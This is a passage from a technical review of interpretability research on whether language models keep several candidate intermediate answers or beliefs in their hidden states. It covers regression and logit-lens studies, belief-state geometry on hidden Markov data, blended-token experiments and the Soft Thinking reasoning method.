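| **y** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **g** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the colour logits are 6, 3, 2 and 1, multiplying by the matrix gives y a logit of 6, b a logit of 3 + 1 = 4 and g a logit of 2. For a lemon or a lump of coal, the colour logits would change but the matrix would stay the same, because it only turns colours into letters.

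Shalev and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the final logits that the regression predicts. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. The mean R² across question types was above 0.5 from two-thirds of the way through the network onward. R² reached 0.86 for calling codes in Llama 2 13B.

They also tracked the logits through the layers. The logits for countries rose in the middle layers, sometimes so far that a country was the most probable next token even though it made no sense there, and then fell as the logits for final answers rose. Setting the hidden states at every earlier position to zero from layer 25 onwards had little effect on Llama 2 13B's output, which shows that the last position already contained nearly everything the model needed.

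The country logits in the middle layers predicted the final answer better, on average, than the answer's own logits in the same layers. Shalev and colleagues took this as support for the role of the intermediate answers. But the comparison favours the country logits, since for calling codes the regression used 117 of them and only nine logits for first digits.

### The tests on invented people and unusual attributes

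A model might have memorised a celebrity's country and the corresponding currency as two separate facts about that person. The regression would then link the two even if the model never derived one from the other. Shalev and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking the 14 questions about 100 invented people, for whom there should be no facts to memorise. A regression fitted only on the real celebrities still predicted the answer logits, with a mean R² above 0.3. It was 0.61 for calling codes in Llama 2 13B.

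This makes memorised pairs a less likely explanation, but an invented name still contains information. "Luna Patel" and "Lucas Ramirez", both on the list, suggest different countries and may suggest different currencies just as directly. At least one name on the list also belongs to a real person, the well-known American music producer Ryan Lewis.

The second test kept the real celebrities and changed the attribute. The model had to give the colour of a celebrity's favourite fruit, or the first letter of their favourite fruit or vegetable. Few texts mention the colour of an actor's favourite fruit, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answer. The researchers fitted new regressions from fruits to colours and from fruits or vegetables to letters, and R² ranged from 0.27 to 0.56 across the four models. I think this is the better of the two tests, because without a memorised answer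 and with several plausible fruits, it would be useful for a model to keep more than one candidate.

### Why a good fit does not show several candidates

A model that represents only one country per prompt could also produce a high R². Suppose three celebrities were born in France, Japan and Brazil, whose calling codes begin with 3, 8 and 5 respectively. A matrix that maps each country to its digit predicts all three answers perfectly, so R² is 1, although no hidden state contained a second candidate. The regression fits differences between prompts, and most of these come from which country ranks first.

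Calling codes are especially easy to predict because their first digits mostly follow world regions, with 2 for Africa and 5 for Latin America. A hidden state that encoded only the region would predict those digits well.

A second analysis by Shalev and colleagues does cover the runners-up. They tested whether a model that ranks France, Belgium and Canada in that order in its middle layers also ranks Paris, Brussels and Ottawa in that order in its output. They sorted the countries in each prompt by their middle-layer logits and listed the final logit of each country's correct answer in the same order. They then averaged the sorted lists over prompts, took the top ten places and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and −1 when one reverses the other. The results varied widely between models, as these figures from two-thirds depth show.

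| Question | R², Llama 2 13B | R², Llama 3 8B | Rank correlation, Llama 2 13B | Rank correlation, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling code | 0.86 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Currency name | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Capital | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.99 | −0.10 |
| Numeric country code | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.10 | −0.44 |
| Russian name | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.95 | −0.68 |

For capitals, the two models have the same R², but the order of the candidates matches in only one of them. A good linear fit therefore does not require the orders to match.

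Even a correlation near 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, averaging over many prompts before comparing the orders can produce a perfect correlation from a weak tendency. Second, some countries share an answer. The calling codes for France and Belgium both start with 3, so if France ranks first and Belgium second, both get the same high final logit, even if the model used only France. The most suggestive result in the study is for capitals, which countries don't share. There the correlation was at least 0.92 in three of the four models.

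It could still have a common cause. Let h stand for what the model knows about a person, and suppose that it determines the country logits and the answer logits separately:

A1 = M h and A2 = N h.

If the hidden state h can be recovered from the country logits (A1), a regression can predict the capital logits (A2) from A1 even if the model never computes one from the other. Shalev and colleagues argue that independent activation is less plausible when several candidates and their corresponding answers rank in the same order. But if a name sounds mostly French and slightly Belgian, the model can rank France above Belgium and Paris above Brussels by two separate routes. Shalev and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses do not show direct causality.

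Zhang and colleagues give another reason for caution about linear fits, which is that a good fit can mean the model has already finished reasoning. In a small model, they fitted a linear map from the hidden state at layer 5 to the final hidden state. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts, where the model had already found the answer and only had to convert it into output. It was clearly worse for two-step questions, where the model still had to combine the intermediate answer with the second relation. Their map used whole hidden states rather than 117 logits, so the comparison is loose.

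Finally, marginalising adds probabilities, while the regression adds logits. In the earlier currency example, countries A, B and C had probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and B and C both used the peso. Taking logarithms gives logits of −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39. A matrix of ones and zeros like the banana matrix gives the franc −0.92 and the peso −2.44, so the franc ranks higher. Adding 10 to each country's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the franc now gets 9.08 and the peso 17.56, so the peso ranks higher. Marginalising gives the peso a probability of 0.60 in both cases. A fitted matrix can use better weights, but no fixed matrix can reproduce marginalising for every set of logits. The equation could therefore exactly fit a model that always committed to one country, but not a model that marginalised exactly.

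A more informative analysis would compare only prompts with the same leading country. For example, it could test whether, among people the model places in France, a higher logit for Belgium goes with a higher logit for Brussels. This would remove the variation that comes from the leading country, though a common cause could still explain any correlation. No study appears to have repeated the regressions on newer models.

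### When the final answer appears first

Distributional reasoning assumes that a model activates a set of countries first and then a set of answers. Models can learn to work in ordered steps. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" In a model that had learned four-step questions, the intermediate answers appeared one after another, from shallow layers to deep ones. The models needed about 20,000 example questions to learn two steps, 200,000 for three and 2 million for four. Each question had only one correct person at each step, so keeping alternatives would have done little to help the models answer.

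In ordinary pretrained models, intermediate answers do not always become readable in the order of the steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., January 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps that the models answered correctly. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer was first readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer was first readable at the question's subject at layer 5.6. At the last token, the answers appeared in reverse order, with the first, second and third intermediate answers at layers 19.4, 13.2 and 6.1, and the final answer at 4.2.

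In individual questions put to Llama 3, they found the final answer before the first intermediate one in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. Biran and colleagues' averages show a weaker form of this pattern. At the last token of Llama 3 70B, the final answer first appeared at layer 30.7 on average and the intermediate answer at layer 35.2, although the two averages cover different sets of queries.

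The size of the effect is uncertain. In GPT-J, the averages for four-step questions were in the opposite order, with the first intermediate answer at layer 5.4 and the final answer at 9.5. Patchscopes can also produce a common country or city by chance, and the second prompt in this experiment began with a description of Syria, which may have made country names more likely. When Liu and colleagues filtered out the outputs least related to the question, the gap in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to between 0.2 and 0.8.

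If the inversion is real, some final answers do not come from the intermediate answers that a lens shows in later layers. A list of countries that appears two-thirds of the way through the network could be a by-product of what the model has retrieved about a person, while the currency came from a direct association. The early answer could also be a first guess that later layers check or replace, so the model may still perform a real second step over several candidates. However, researchers cannot infer such a step from the order in which the answers become readable.

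Liu and colleagues propose that a model combines several routes to the answer:

P(answer | question) = Σ_π P(π | question) · P(answer | π, question),

where each π is a route, such as working through the steps or recalling the answer directly. This has the same form as marginalising, but the sum is over routes instead of candidates. Both routes could involve only France, one going through the country and the other straight to the currency. Their phrase "superposition of reasoning paths" therefore describes something different from candidate superposition.

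### Intermediate answers across filler tokens

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, July 2026) examined two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they computed over filler tokens. One task was to add two numbers the model had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. With ten filler dots between the question and the answer, the logit lens showed the first number mainly at the first few dots and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

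The model used what was stored at these positions. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that differed only in the first fact and copied the stored attention data for the filler tokens from one run into the other. Across 405 pairs, this moved the answer to the question the data came from up 70 places in the model's ranking. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable produced 93% of that shift. Copying the remaining 41 positions moved the answer by 12 places.

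They also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They pooled the logit-lens scores from all the filler positions and the second half of the layers, then gave the 50 highest-scoring tokens to another language model. Its top two guesses included the right values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and the model being studied. For DeepSeek V3 on the addition task, the rate fell from 82% to 39% when they replaced the correct numbers in the list with random ones, so the second model was mostly selecting from the list rather than inventing plausible values.

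This is good evidence that a model can store several intermediate results at different positions and use each of them, so a search for candidates should examine more than one hidden state. But the atomic numbers here, 74 for tungsten and 6 for carbon, are parts of the same calculation rather than competing answers to a question.

The experiment was not designed to detect competing intermediate answers. Its maps of the filler positions count how often the top number is exactly the correct one, so they would not show a second candidate for tungsten, such as 73 alongside the correct 74. The pooled list could include 73, but it would not show whether 73 and 74 were present together. When the decoding failed, the top tokens were often off by one, which could mean either a competing value or an imprecise code for a single number. Brauer and colleagues say their method may be unable to read intermediate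 results that are distributions.

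## Can a represented distribution be checked against the correct one?

A lens or probe may suggest that a model gives France a weight of 0.6 and Belgium 0.4 as a writer's birthplace, but for factual questions like this, researchers have nothing to check those weights against. Anyone who knows the country should give it a probability of 1. A model that hasn't learned the country should spread its probability according to its training text, but nobody can work out which weights trillions of tokens support. Researchers can test calibration, meaning whether countries given a weight of 0.4 are correct 40% of the time. That test is weak, because a model could pass it by giving every country the same probability for every writer, equal to the share of writers born there.

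Synthetic data remove this problem. A hidden Markov process has an unseen state that changes by fixed probabilities, and it emits a visible token at each step with probabilities that depend on the state. Researchers who generate sequences this way can use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly what an ideal observer should believe about the unseen state after every token. (This unseen state belongs to the process and is not one of the model's hidden states.)

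### Bayes' rule with three unseen states

Several of the studies below use Mess3, a family of processes. One version has hidden states 1, 2 and 3 and tokens A, B and C. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.70 and changes to each of the other states with probability 0.15. The resulting state then emits its own token (A for 1, B for 2, C for 3) with probability 0.60 and each of the other tokens with probability 0.20.

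Before any token appears, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first token is A, the probabilities become 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. If the second is B, they are updated again.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the possible change of state | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Probability of emitting B | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
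| Belief after A and B | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

The products add up to 0.304, and dividing each by that total gives the last row. In matrix form,

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where η is the row of current probabilities, T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another while emitting token x, and **1** is a column of ones that adds up the products.

Because the three probabilities sum to 1, each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and a state's probability is the point's distance from the side opposite that state's corner, as a fraction of the triangle's height. In the example, the point starts at the centre, moves towards corner 1 after A and towards corner 2 after B. Plotting the beliefs for all possible sequences gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

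To predict the third token, the observer has to average the predictions from each state, weighted by the state's probability. This gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30, whereas committing to state 2 would give 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the actual next token. Here the loss averages 1.094 with the weighted average and 1.118 with commitment to state 2, so training favours keeping all three candidates.

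### The triangle inside a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 sequences. The model saw only the tokens. The researchers then ran it on every possible input sequence, recorded its final-layer hidden states (64 numbers each), and fitted a linear regression from each hidden state a to the correct belief b:

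b ≈ W a + c.

The fitted points reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, or a typical error of about 0.02. The error was similar when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, the regression put every point at the centre of the triangle. The fit also improved gradually during training. This regression had to reproduce a different exact distribution for each sequence, whereas the birthplace probe's uncertainty could come from its own training labels.

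In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so this process alone can't show whether the model tracks more than its next prediction. In the worked example, the probability of A is always 0.26 plus 0.22 times the probability of state 1. Shai and colleagues therefore used a second process, which emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Distances between the model's representations of these beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

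Training on the next token can reward these extra distinctions because two beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token may give different predictions for a later one. The regression worked well only when it used the hidden states of all layers together. No single layer contained the whole distribution, so searching one layer for candidates could miss a distribution that the model represents.

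### Whether the model uses the belief

The 2024 study did not test whether changing the represented belief changes the model's predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested this on the same Mess3 network in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They first fitted an ordinary regression that recovered the beliefs from the hidden states almost perfectly, with an error of about 0.0001. When they then changed the hidden states so that the regression gave a different belief, the model's predictions barely changed.

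The explanation lies in how regression assigns weights. If one describes the hidden states by uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression sets λ to zero. A direction with variance 10 and covariance 1 then gets a weight of 0.1, while one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.0001 gets a weight of 1. The regression relies mostly on the second direction, even if the model ignores it. With λ/n at 0.01, the weights become about 0.1 and 0.01. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance held over 90% of the ordinary regression's squared weight.

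Adding the penalty made the readout about 40 times less accurate, but changes along its directions now shifted the predictions mostly as Bayes' rule requires. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty that gave the best steering, which somewhat favours this result. However, they fitted every regression only to read beliefs, and none would have steered well if the model did not use the belief. So the small transformer computes with a graded distribution, although it uses a more distorted triangle than the near-perfect fractal suggests.

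*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) also proposes that such experiments test whether the states read from a network follow the right transitions on new data, and compare the results with those from an untrained transformer.

### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule works one token at a time, with each belief computed from the previous one, whereas an attention layer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how one-layer transformers deal with this on Mess3. Attention starts from the belief before any tokens, π, and adds a separate correction for each token:

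r = π + Σₛ ζᵈ⁻ˢ (bₛ − π).

Here d is the current position, bₛ is the belief justified by the token at position s alone, and ζ is a decay factor equal to 1 minus three times the probability of moving to a particular other state. In the worked example, ζ = 1 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.55. Token A alone justifies probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, which differ from 1/3 by +0.267, −0.133 and −0.133. One step later, these corrections shrink to +0.147, −0.073 and −0.073. Adding them and the corrections for B to 1/3 gives 0.347, 0.527 and 0.127, fairly close to the exact 0.316, 0.513 and 0.171.

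The trained models' attention weights decayed with distance at about this rate. After attention, their hidden states formed the fractal this formula predicts, which differs from the correct one. The multi-layer perceptron then bent it into approximately the correct shape. The formula also predicted a failure when the process moves to each of the other states with a probability above 1/3, because ζ is then negative and the corrections must alternate in sign, but attention weights can't be negative. Models with one attention head did worse on such processes, and models with two heads learned the predicted solution.

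The sum is not always a valid distribution, because it can be negative for some states. If each state emits its own token with probability 0.85 and moves to each other state with probability 0.05, the sum for state 3 after the sequence A, B is −0.14. This may be one reason the formula fitted best when states emitted their own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal et al., 2025) reports that other small transformers came very close to exact inference, matching the correct distributions to within 0.001 to 0.0001 bits on tasks where they could not have memorised the answers. Multi-layer perceptrons of the same capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger.

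When several things are uncertain, transformers tend to store a separate belief about each. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes with three-dimensional beliefs into a single stream of tokens. A joint distribution needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate distributions need 5 × 2 = 10. The trained models used about 10. Separate beliefs lose information when the unknowns depend on each other. If a writer is either a French poet or a Peruvian novelist, storing 50/50 for country and 50/50 for genre also allows for a French novelist. When the processes did depend on each other, the models learned separate beliefs first and gradually added dimensions for the connections.

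### Testing the Jacobian lens on known beliefs

Unlike all these regressions, the Jacobian lens doesn't require the correct beliefs in advance. Ostrow and colleagues used hidden Markov data to test whether it could find beliefs. Their process had three independent variables, each moving around a ring of two or eight states. Each token either revealed all three states or was blank. The exact Bayes filter resets whenever a token reveals the states, and its beliefs move closer to uniform with each blank that follows. For instance, if a two-state variable keeps its value with probability 0.9 per step and is otherwise redrawn at random, the probability that it has its last revealed value after five blanks is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.80.

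The researchers trained two-layer transformers until the models predicted as well as the filter. In one test, the three variables differed only in how long they tended to keep their values, with persistence probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. In every training run, the strongest directions of the J-lens corresponded to these variables, with the most persistent first. In another test, the variables moved 0, 2 or 4 places per step around a ring of eight. In the theory, the stationary variable ranks first because its effect on later tokens is the most consistent. This order appeared in every run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

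In a third test, a visible key sometimes reversed the meaning of a token. The ranking again followed the theory, but some of the lens's directions tracked the key, or whether the token was blank, instead of a belief. The theory could also predict how persistent one variable had to be to overtake another in the ranking. The persistence at which this happened in the transformers differed from the prediction by up to about 0.07.

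These results support using the J-lens to locate beliefs whose correct values nobody knows. But the tests compared only directions and their order. They did not compare the lens's scores with the filter's probabilities.

### From synthetic sequences to pretrained models

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) made this comparison on more realistic text. As Gemma-2-2B wrote ordinary documents, Jerpelea shifted its hidden states in one of eight directions, switching between neighbouring directions on a ring according to fixed probabilities. An observer with full access to Gemma could calculate the exact probability of each direction. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on the resulting text encoded an approximation of these probabilities, with an R² of 0.49. The direction it represented as most probable was correct for 57.7% of tokens, compared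 with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A model trained on text in which the directions changed at random rather than along the ring reached an R² of 0.41, so most of the fit came from recognising the current direction and only a little from learning which one could follow.

Larger pretrained models can also infer hidden Markov processes from a prompt. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3-1.7B long sequences from processes with three or four unseen states. A linear probe could read the correct beliefs about these states, and when they changed the model's hidden state so that the probe read a different belief, the model's prediction shifted accordingly. A probe could also read the beliefs in OLMo-2-1B, but even replacing the whole hidden state at the tested position did not shift that model's prediction as expected. Dai and colleagues conclude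 that the models approximate Bayesian inference from a short window of recent tokens rather than performing it exactly. Qwen's representation can therefore be graded and affect its output but still differ from the correct distribution.

In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B was given numbers drawn from a normal distribution and learned to predict numbers with the same mean and spread. The hidden states for different means lay along a curve. Moving the hidden state in a straight line from the one for a mean of 300 towards the one for 700 gave predictions centred on 500 but far too widely spread. Experiments that mix two candidates by averaging their hidden states could distort predictions in the same way. However, the spread the model learned to predict mostly reflects variation in the data, not uncertainty about the mean. After 1,000 numbers with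 a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer can estimate the mean to within about 3, so a wide range of predicted numbers doesn't imply several candidate means.

The exact comparison is not possible for beliefs found in ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangle-like structures in Gemma-2-9B and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, position within the structure predicted the next token better than any single feature did. One of these five, apparently related to grammatical person, also gave the best steering result. The groups concern grammar and style rather than answers to questions, and no correct distribution is available for them.

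*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies the closest case to an intermediate answer. A model must infer a traveller's preferences to recommend one of three flights, and a Bayesian assistant supplies the correct probability distribution over five possible values for each preference. Linear probes recovered beliefs consistent with the assistant's, but the researchers could not tell whether those beliefs affected the recommendations.

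No study appears to have made this comparison for the intermediate answer to a factual question in a large pretrained model. The results from small transformers don't guarantee that such a model's distribution would match the correct one. In a hidden Markov process, the same unseen state affects token after token, so a model predicts better by tracking it throughout the text. A writer's country may matter for only one answer, and the model has to infer the country and use it within the layers available before that answer. Training rewards a model for giving "peso" a probability of 0.60 when that is correct, but the model can learn to do this from direct associations between the writer and the currency, without representing a distribution over countries.

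## How many candidates can a pretrained model hold, and when does it settle on one?

Small transformers trained on data from hidden Markov models can keep a weight on every candidate. To find how many candidates large pretrained models can hold, researchers have given them many words and counted how many can be recovered from a hidden state. They have also fed models blends of words to find the layer at which one word dominates.

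### Lists of 80 words

A typical hidden state has about 25 active J-lens vectors, but several can express the same idea, so this number is not the number of candidates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a more direct count, made while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read lists of 80 words. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens at each comma and counted a list word as present if it ranked in the top 25 at any layer from 38% to 92% of the way through the network.

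With unrelated words, the count was about six across all these layers and one or two at a single layer. It stayed the same as the list grew, because earlier words dropped out as new ones arrived.

Words from a single category behaved very differently. After just the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". After a few animals, nearly all 80 words on the list appeared somewhere in the middle layers, including those the model had not reached yet. No single layer could have shown them all, because the lens's top 25 includes only 25 words per layer. When the list switched to colours, most of the animals disappeared after one colour. Within one category, words stayed visible long after the model had read them, so the animals disappeared because the subject changed, not because of the number of words in between.

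Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model was representing the animals' shared category rather than recalling dozens of separate animals. The lens displayed that one category as many individual animals.

The candidates for an intermediate answer nearly always belong to the same category, so when a readout is full of countries, the model may have narrowed the answer only to the category of countries. This could also explain the rise in country logits that Shalev and colleagues observed in the middle layers.

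The figure of six for unrelated words isn't a hard limit either. The model only had to read the lists, and attention could retrieve a word from the position where it appeared, so the word didn't need to stay in the hidden state at a comma ten words later. A task that required combining all the words might produce a higher count.

### Two tasks at once

Gurnee and colleagues also told the model to concentrate on two things while it copied an unrelated sentence. In one version, both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals. When one concept was in the lens's top 10 at a token, the other was too 46% of the time. The figure was 53% in a control that measured the two concepts in separate prompts, so they hardly interfered with each other.

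In the other version, the model had to think about a concept and also work out 3² − 2. The concept and the answer appeared at the same token 9% of the time, compared with 29% in the control. In one example, the fruit appeared at one fragment of the copied sentence and the number seven at another. The answer reached the lens's top five somewhere in the response in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model only had to do the arithmetic.

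A single state can evidently hold two unrelated ideas when neither requires computation, but a calculation tends to exclude other content from its token position. The finding about calculations is more relevant here because intermediate answers usually have to be computed. However, the experiment did not test rival answers, since fruits and farm animals do not compete to answer the same question and 3² − 2 has only one value. It suggests that a second candidate might appear at a different token, but does not show that the model would keep one.

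### A blend of two countries

To create direct competition, Gurnee and colleagues blended two country names at the model's input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with

e = α e_A + (1 − α) e_B,

where e_A and e_B are the embeddings of the two countries, the vectors the model looks up for each token before its first layer. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences and varied α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they then measured how far the hidden state h(α) had moved from the pure B state towards the pure A state:

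share(α) = ⟨h(α) − h(0), h(1) − h(0)⟩ / ‖h(1) − h(0)‖².

In the early layers, the share roughly equaled α, as it would if the layers preserved the blend exactly. From about 38% of the way through the network, the share was close to 0 or 1 for most blends and switched between them over a narrow range of α. If the layers preserved the blend exactly, α would have to change by 0.8 to move the share from 0.1 to 0.9. The change actually needed fell steeply between 21% and 42% of the network's depth.

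An average share of 0.5 could mean that every state sits halfway between countries A and B, or that half of the states are at A and half at B. The researchers therefore examined individual sentences, using the most ambiguous blend for each pair. In early layers, the states sat near the middle. By halfway through the network, their components along the two countries' J-lens directions had split into two clusters, one near each country. The rest of the state split somewhat later. With the blend held fixed, the surrounding sentence determined which country the state ended up near.

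Earlier experiments found similar jumps. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes large regions of hidden-state space where a model's output hardly changes. It also cites work on GPT-2 in which moving steadily from one hidden state to another changed the output unevenly.

### The case for Soft Thinking

Some reasoning methods depend on models doing better than this with blends. In an ordinary chain of thought, a program draws one token at each step and discards the probabilities of all the others. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, proposed feeding the model an average instead:

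ẽ = Σ_k p_k e_k,

where p_k is the model's probability for token k and e_k is that token's embedding. In practice they kept only the most probable tokens (10 or 15 worked best) and rescaled their weights. The method needs no training. The model reasons in these soft tokens until the likeliest next token is the marker that ends its thinking, and then writes its answer as ordinary text.

Zhang and colleagues claim that soft tokens preserve a "superposition" of reasoning paths and let the model explore them in parallel. Their mathematical argument starts from marginalising. If x is the question, y an answer and t the first reasoning token, then

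p(y | x) = Σ_t p(t | x) · p(y | x, t).

Soft Thinking replaces this sum with a single run on the average token, and does the same at every later step. The two results are equal if the answer probabilities depend linearly on the blend. In the earlier currency example, a linear model given a blend of the three countries would favour "peso", while a model that treated the blend as its largest component would answer "franc". The argument therefore depends on linearity, which the experiment with blended countries puts in doubt.

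Zhang and colleagues reported better results than with ordinary written reasoning. The reasoning model QwQ-32B's average accuracy on four maths and science benchmarks rose from 83.84% to 86.32%, and another model's reasoning became 22.4% shorter. But about two-thirds of QwQ-32B's gain came from solving roughly two more of the 30 competition problems in AIME 2024. The figures also come from the best of several settings.

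The gain also depended on a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning once the model's next-token entropy has stayed low for a set number of steps. Without it, the model tended to repeat itself, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to soft tokens being unlike anything in its training. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 76.88% with written reasoning, 73.33% with soft tokens alone and 83.33% with soft tokens and Cold Stop.

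Zhang and colleagues give the calculation of 43 × 34 as an example of exploration. At one point, the model's soft tokens mixed 4 and 30 as the next number to multiply by. But 34 is 30 + 4, so the calculation needs both products, and the mixture reflected two possible orders for the steps rather than two rival answers.

### Do soft tokens carry more than one path?

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested the claim on nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. At each step, they compared the model's prediction after a soft token with its predictions after the most probable and second most probable tokens, each on its own. The soft token's prediction was usually almost identical to the most probable token's, and often as different as possible from the second most probable token's.

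In April 2026, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached the same conclusion by applying the logit lens at five layers of QwQ-32B and measuring the entropy of each readout. If soft tokens kept several paths open, entropy should have been higher than in ordinary written reasoning. The two profiles were nearly the same, high in the early and middle layers and close to zero at the end. The comparison used 500 problems according to the caption, but five according to the appendix. They then replaced single soft tokens with their most probable component. The hidden states before and after the replacement had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

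That number shows very little about what the model does with a mixture, because the soft tokens had an average entropy of only 0.18 nats. A blend of two tokens has that entropy when their weights are about 0.955 and 0.045, while an even split has 0.69. If the two embeddings have equal length and are at right angles, the 0.955/0.045 blend has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with its main component before the model processes it, so a model that preserved the blend perfectly would also score close to 1. Most of Wu and colleagues' million steps probably have the same problem. The measurements do show that Soft Thinking rarely gives the model a real mixture, as Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also point out.

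Both groups also tested more balanced mixtures. Wu and colleagues chose steps at which the two leading tokens pointed in different directions and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens to count how many of the top words from each single-token run also appeared in the mixed run. Words from both runs became more common over the first two or three layers. After that, words from the first token's run dominated and those from the second's declined. The logit lens is least reliable in early layers, so the timing is uncertain, but the later decline is good evidence that the model favoured one path.

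When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave equal weights to the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens, QwQ-32B's middle-layer readouts still came close to those for the single most probable token. Equal weights don't show which token was most probable, so the model presumably recovered it from the preceding text. Even with three equally weighted tokens at every step, the model solved 93.97% of the problems in the MATH500 benchmark, though its reasoning was about 25% longer than ordinary written reasoning. However, the readouts are logit-lens distributions, which are spread out in the middle layers and can look alike even when the underlying states differ.

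Neither group reproduced the gain in accuracy. In Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' runs, QwQ-32B scored 97.08% on MATH500 with written reasoning and at most 96.84% with probability-weighted soft tokens. On AIME 2024, it scored 77.29% with written reasoning and at most 76.25% with soft tokens. The soft reasoning was up to 7% shorter on MATH500 and up to 12% shorter on AIME 2024.

### Does pretraining cause the collapse?

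Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that models learn to discard mixtures because pretraining rewards them for predicting one definite next token. To test this, they blended randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and fed the blends to Pythia-1B. In the finished model, logit-lens entropy fell sharply in the last layers, regardless of how many tokens were blended. In a copy with random weights, it stayed near its maximum in every layer. Final-layer entropy fell gradually across copies of the model saved at successive points in pretraining.

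The untrained model's high final-layer entropy doesn't show that it preserved the blend, because entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, not how many tokens of the blend it still represents. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the maximum entropy is about 10.8 nats, while a readout that showed three blended tokens equally and nothing else would have only 1.1. An untrained model gives nearly uniform predictions for any input, including a single ordinary token, and its entropy falls during training as it learns to predict text.

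*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, September 2026) avoids this problem by measuring the blend directly. It uses the same projection as the experiment with blended countries to compare the weight recovered from a hidden state with the input weight. A score of 1 means the model preserves the weight exactly, and a score of 0 means it jumps from one token to the other when the weight passes 0.5. Backour compared each trained model with five randomly initialised copies of the same architecture.

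| Model | Final-layer score, trained | Final-layer score, untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.475 | 0.765 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.160 | 0.569 |

The architecture alone distorts the blend somewhat, and training makes it much worse. The larger models also preserve blends less well. These results support Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' explanation better than their entropy measurements do.

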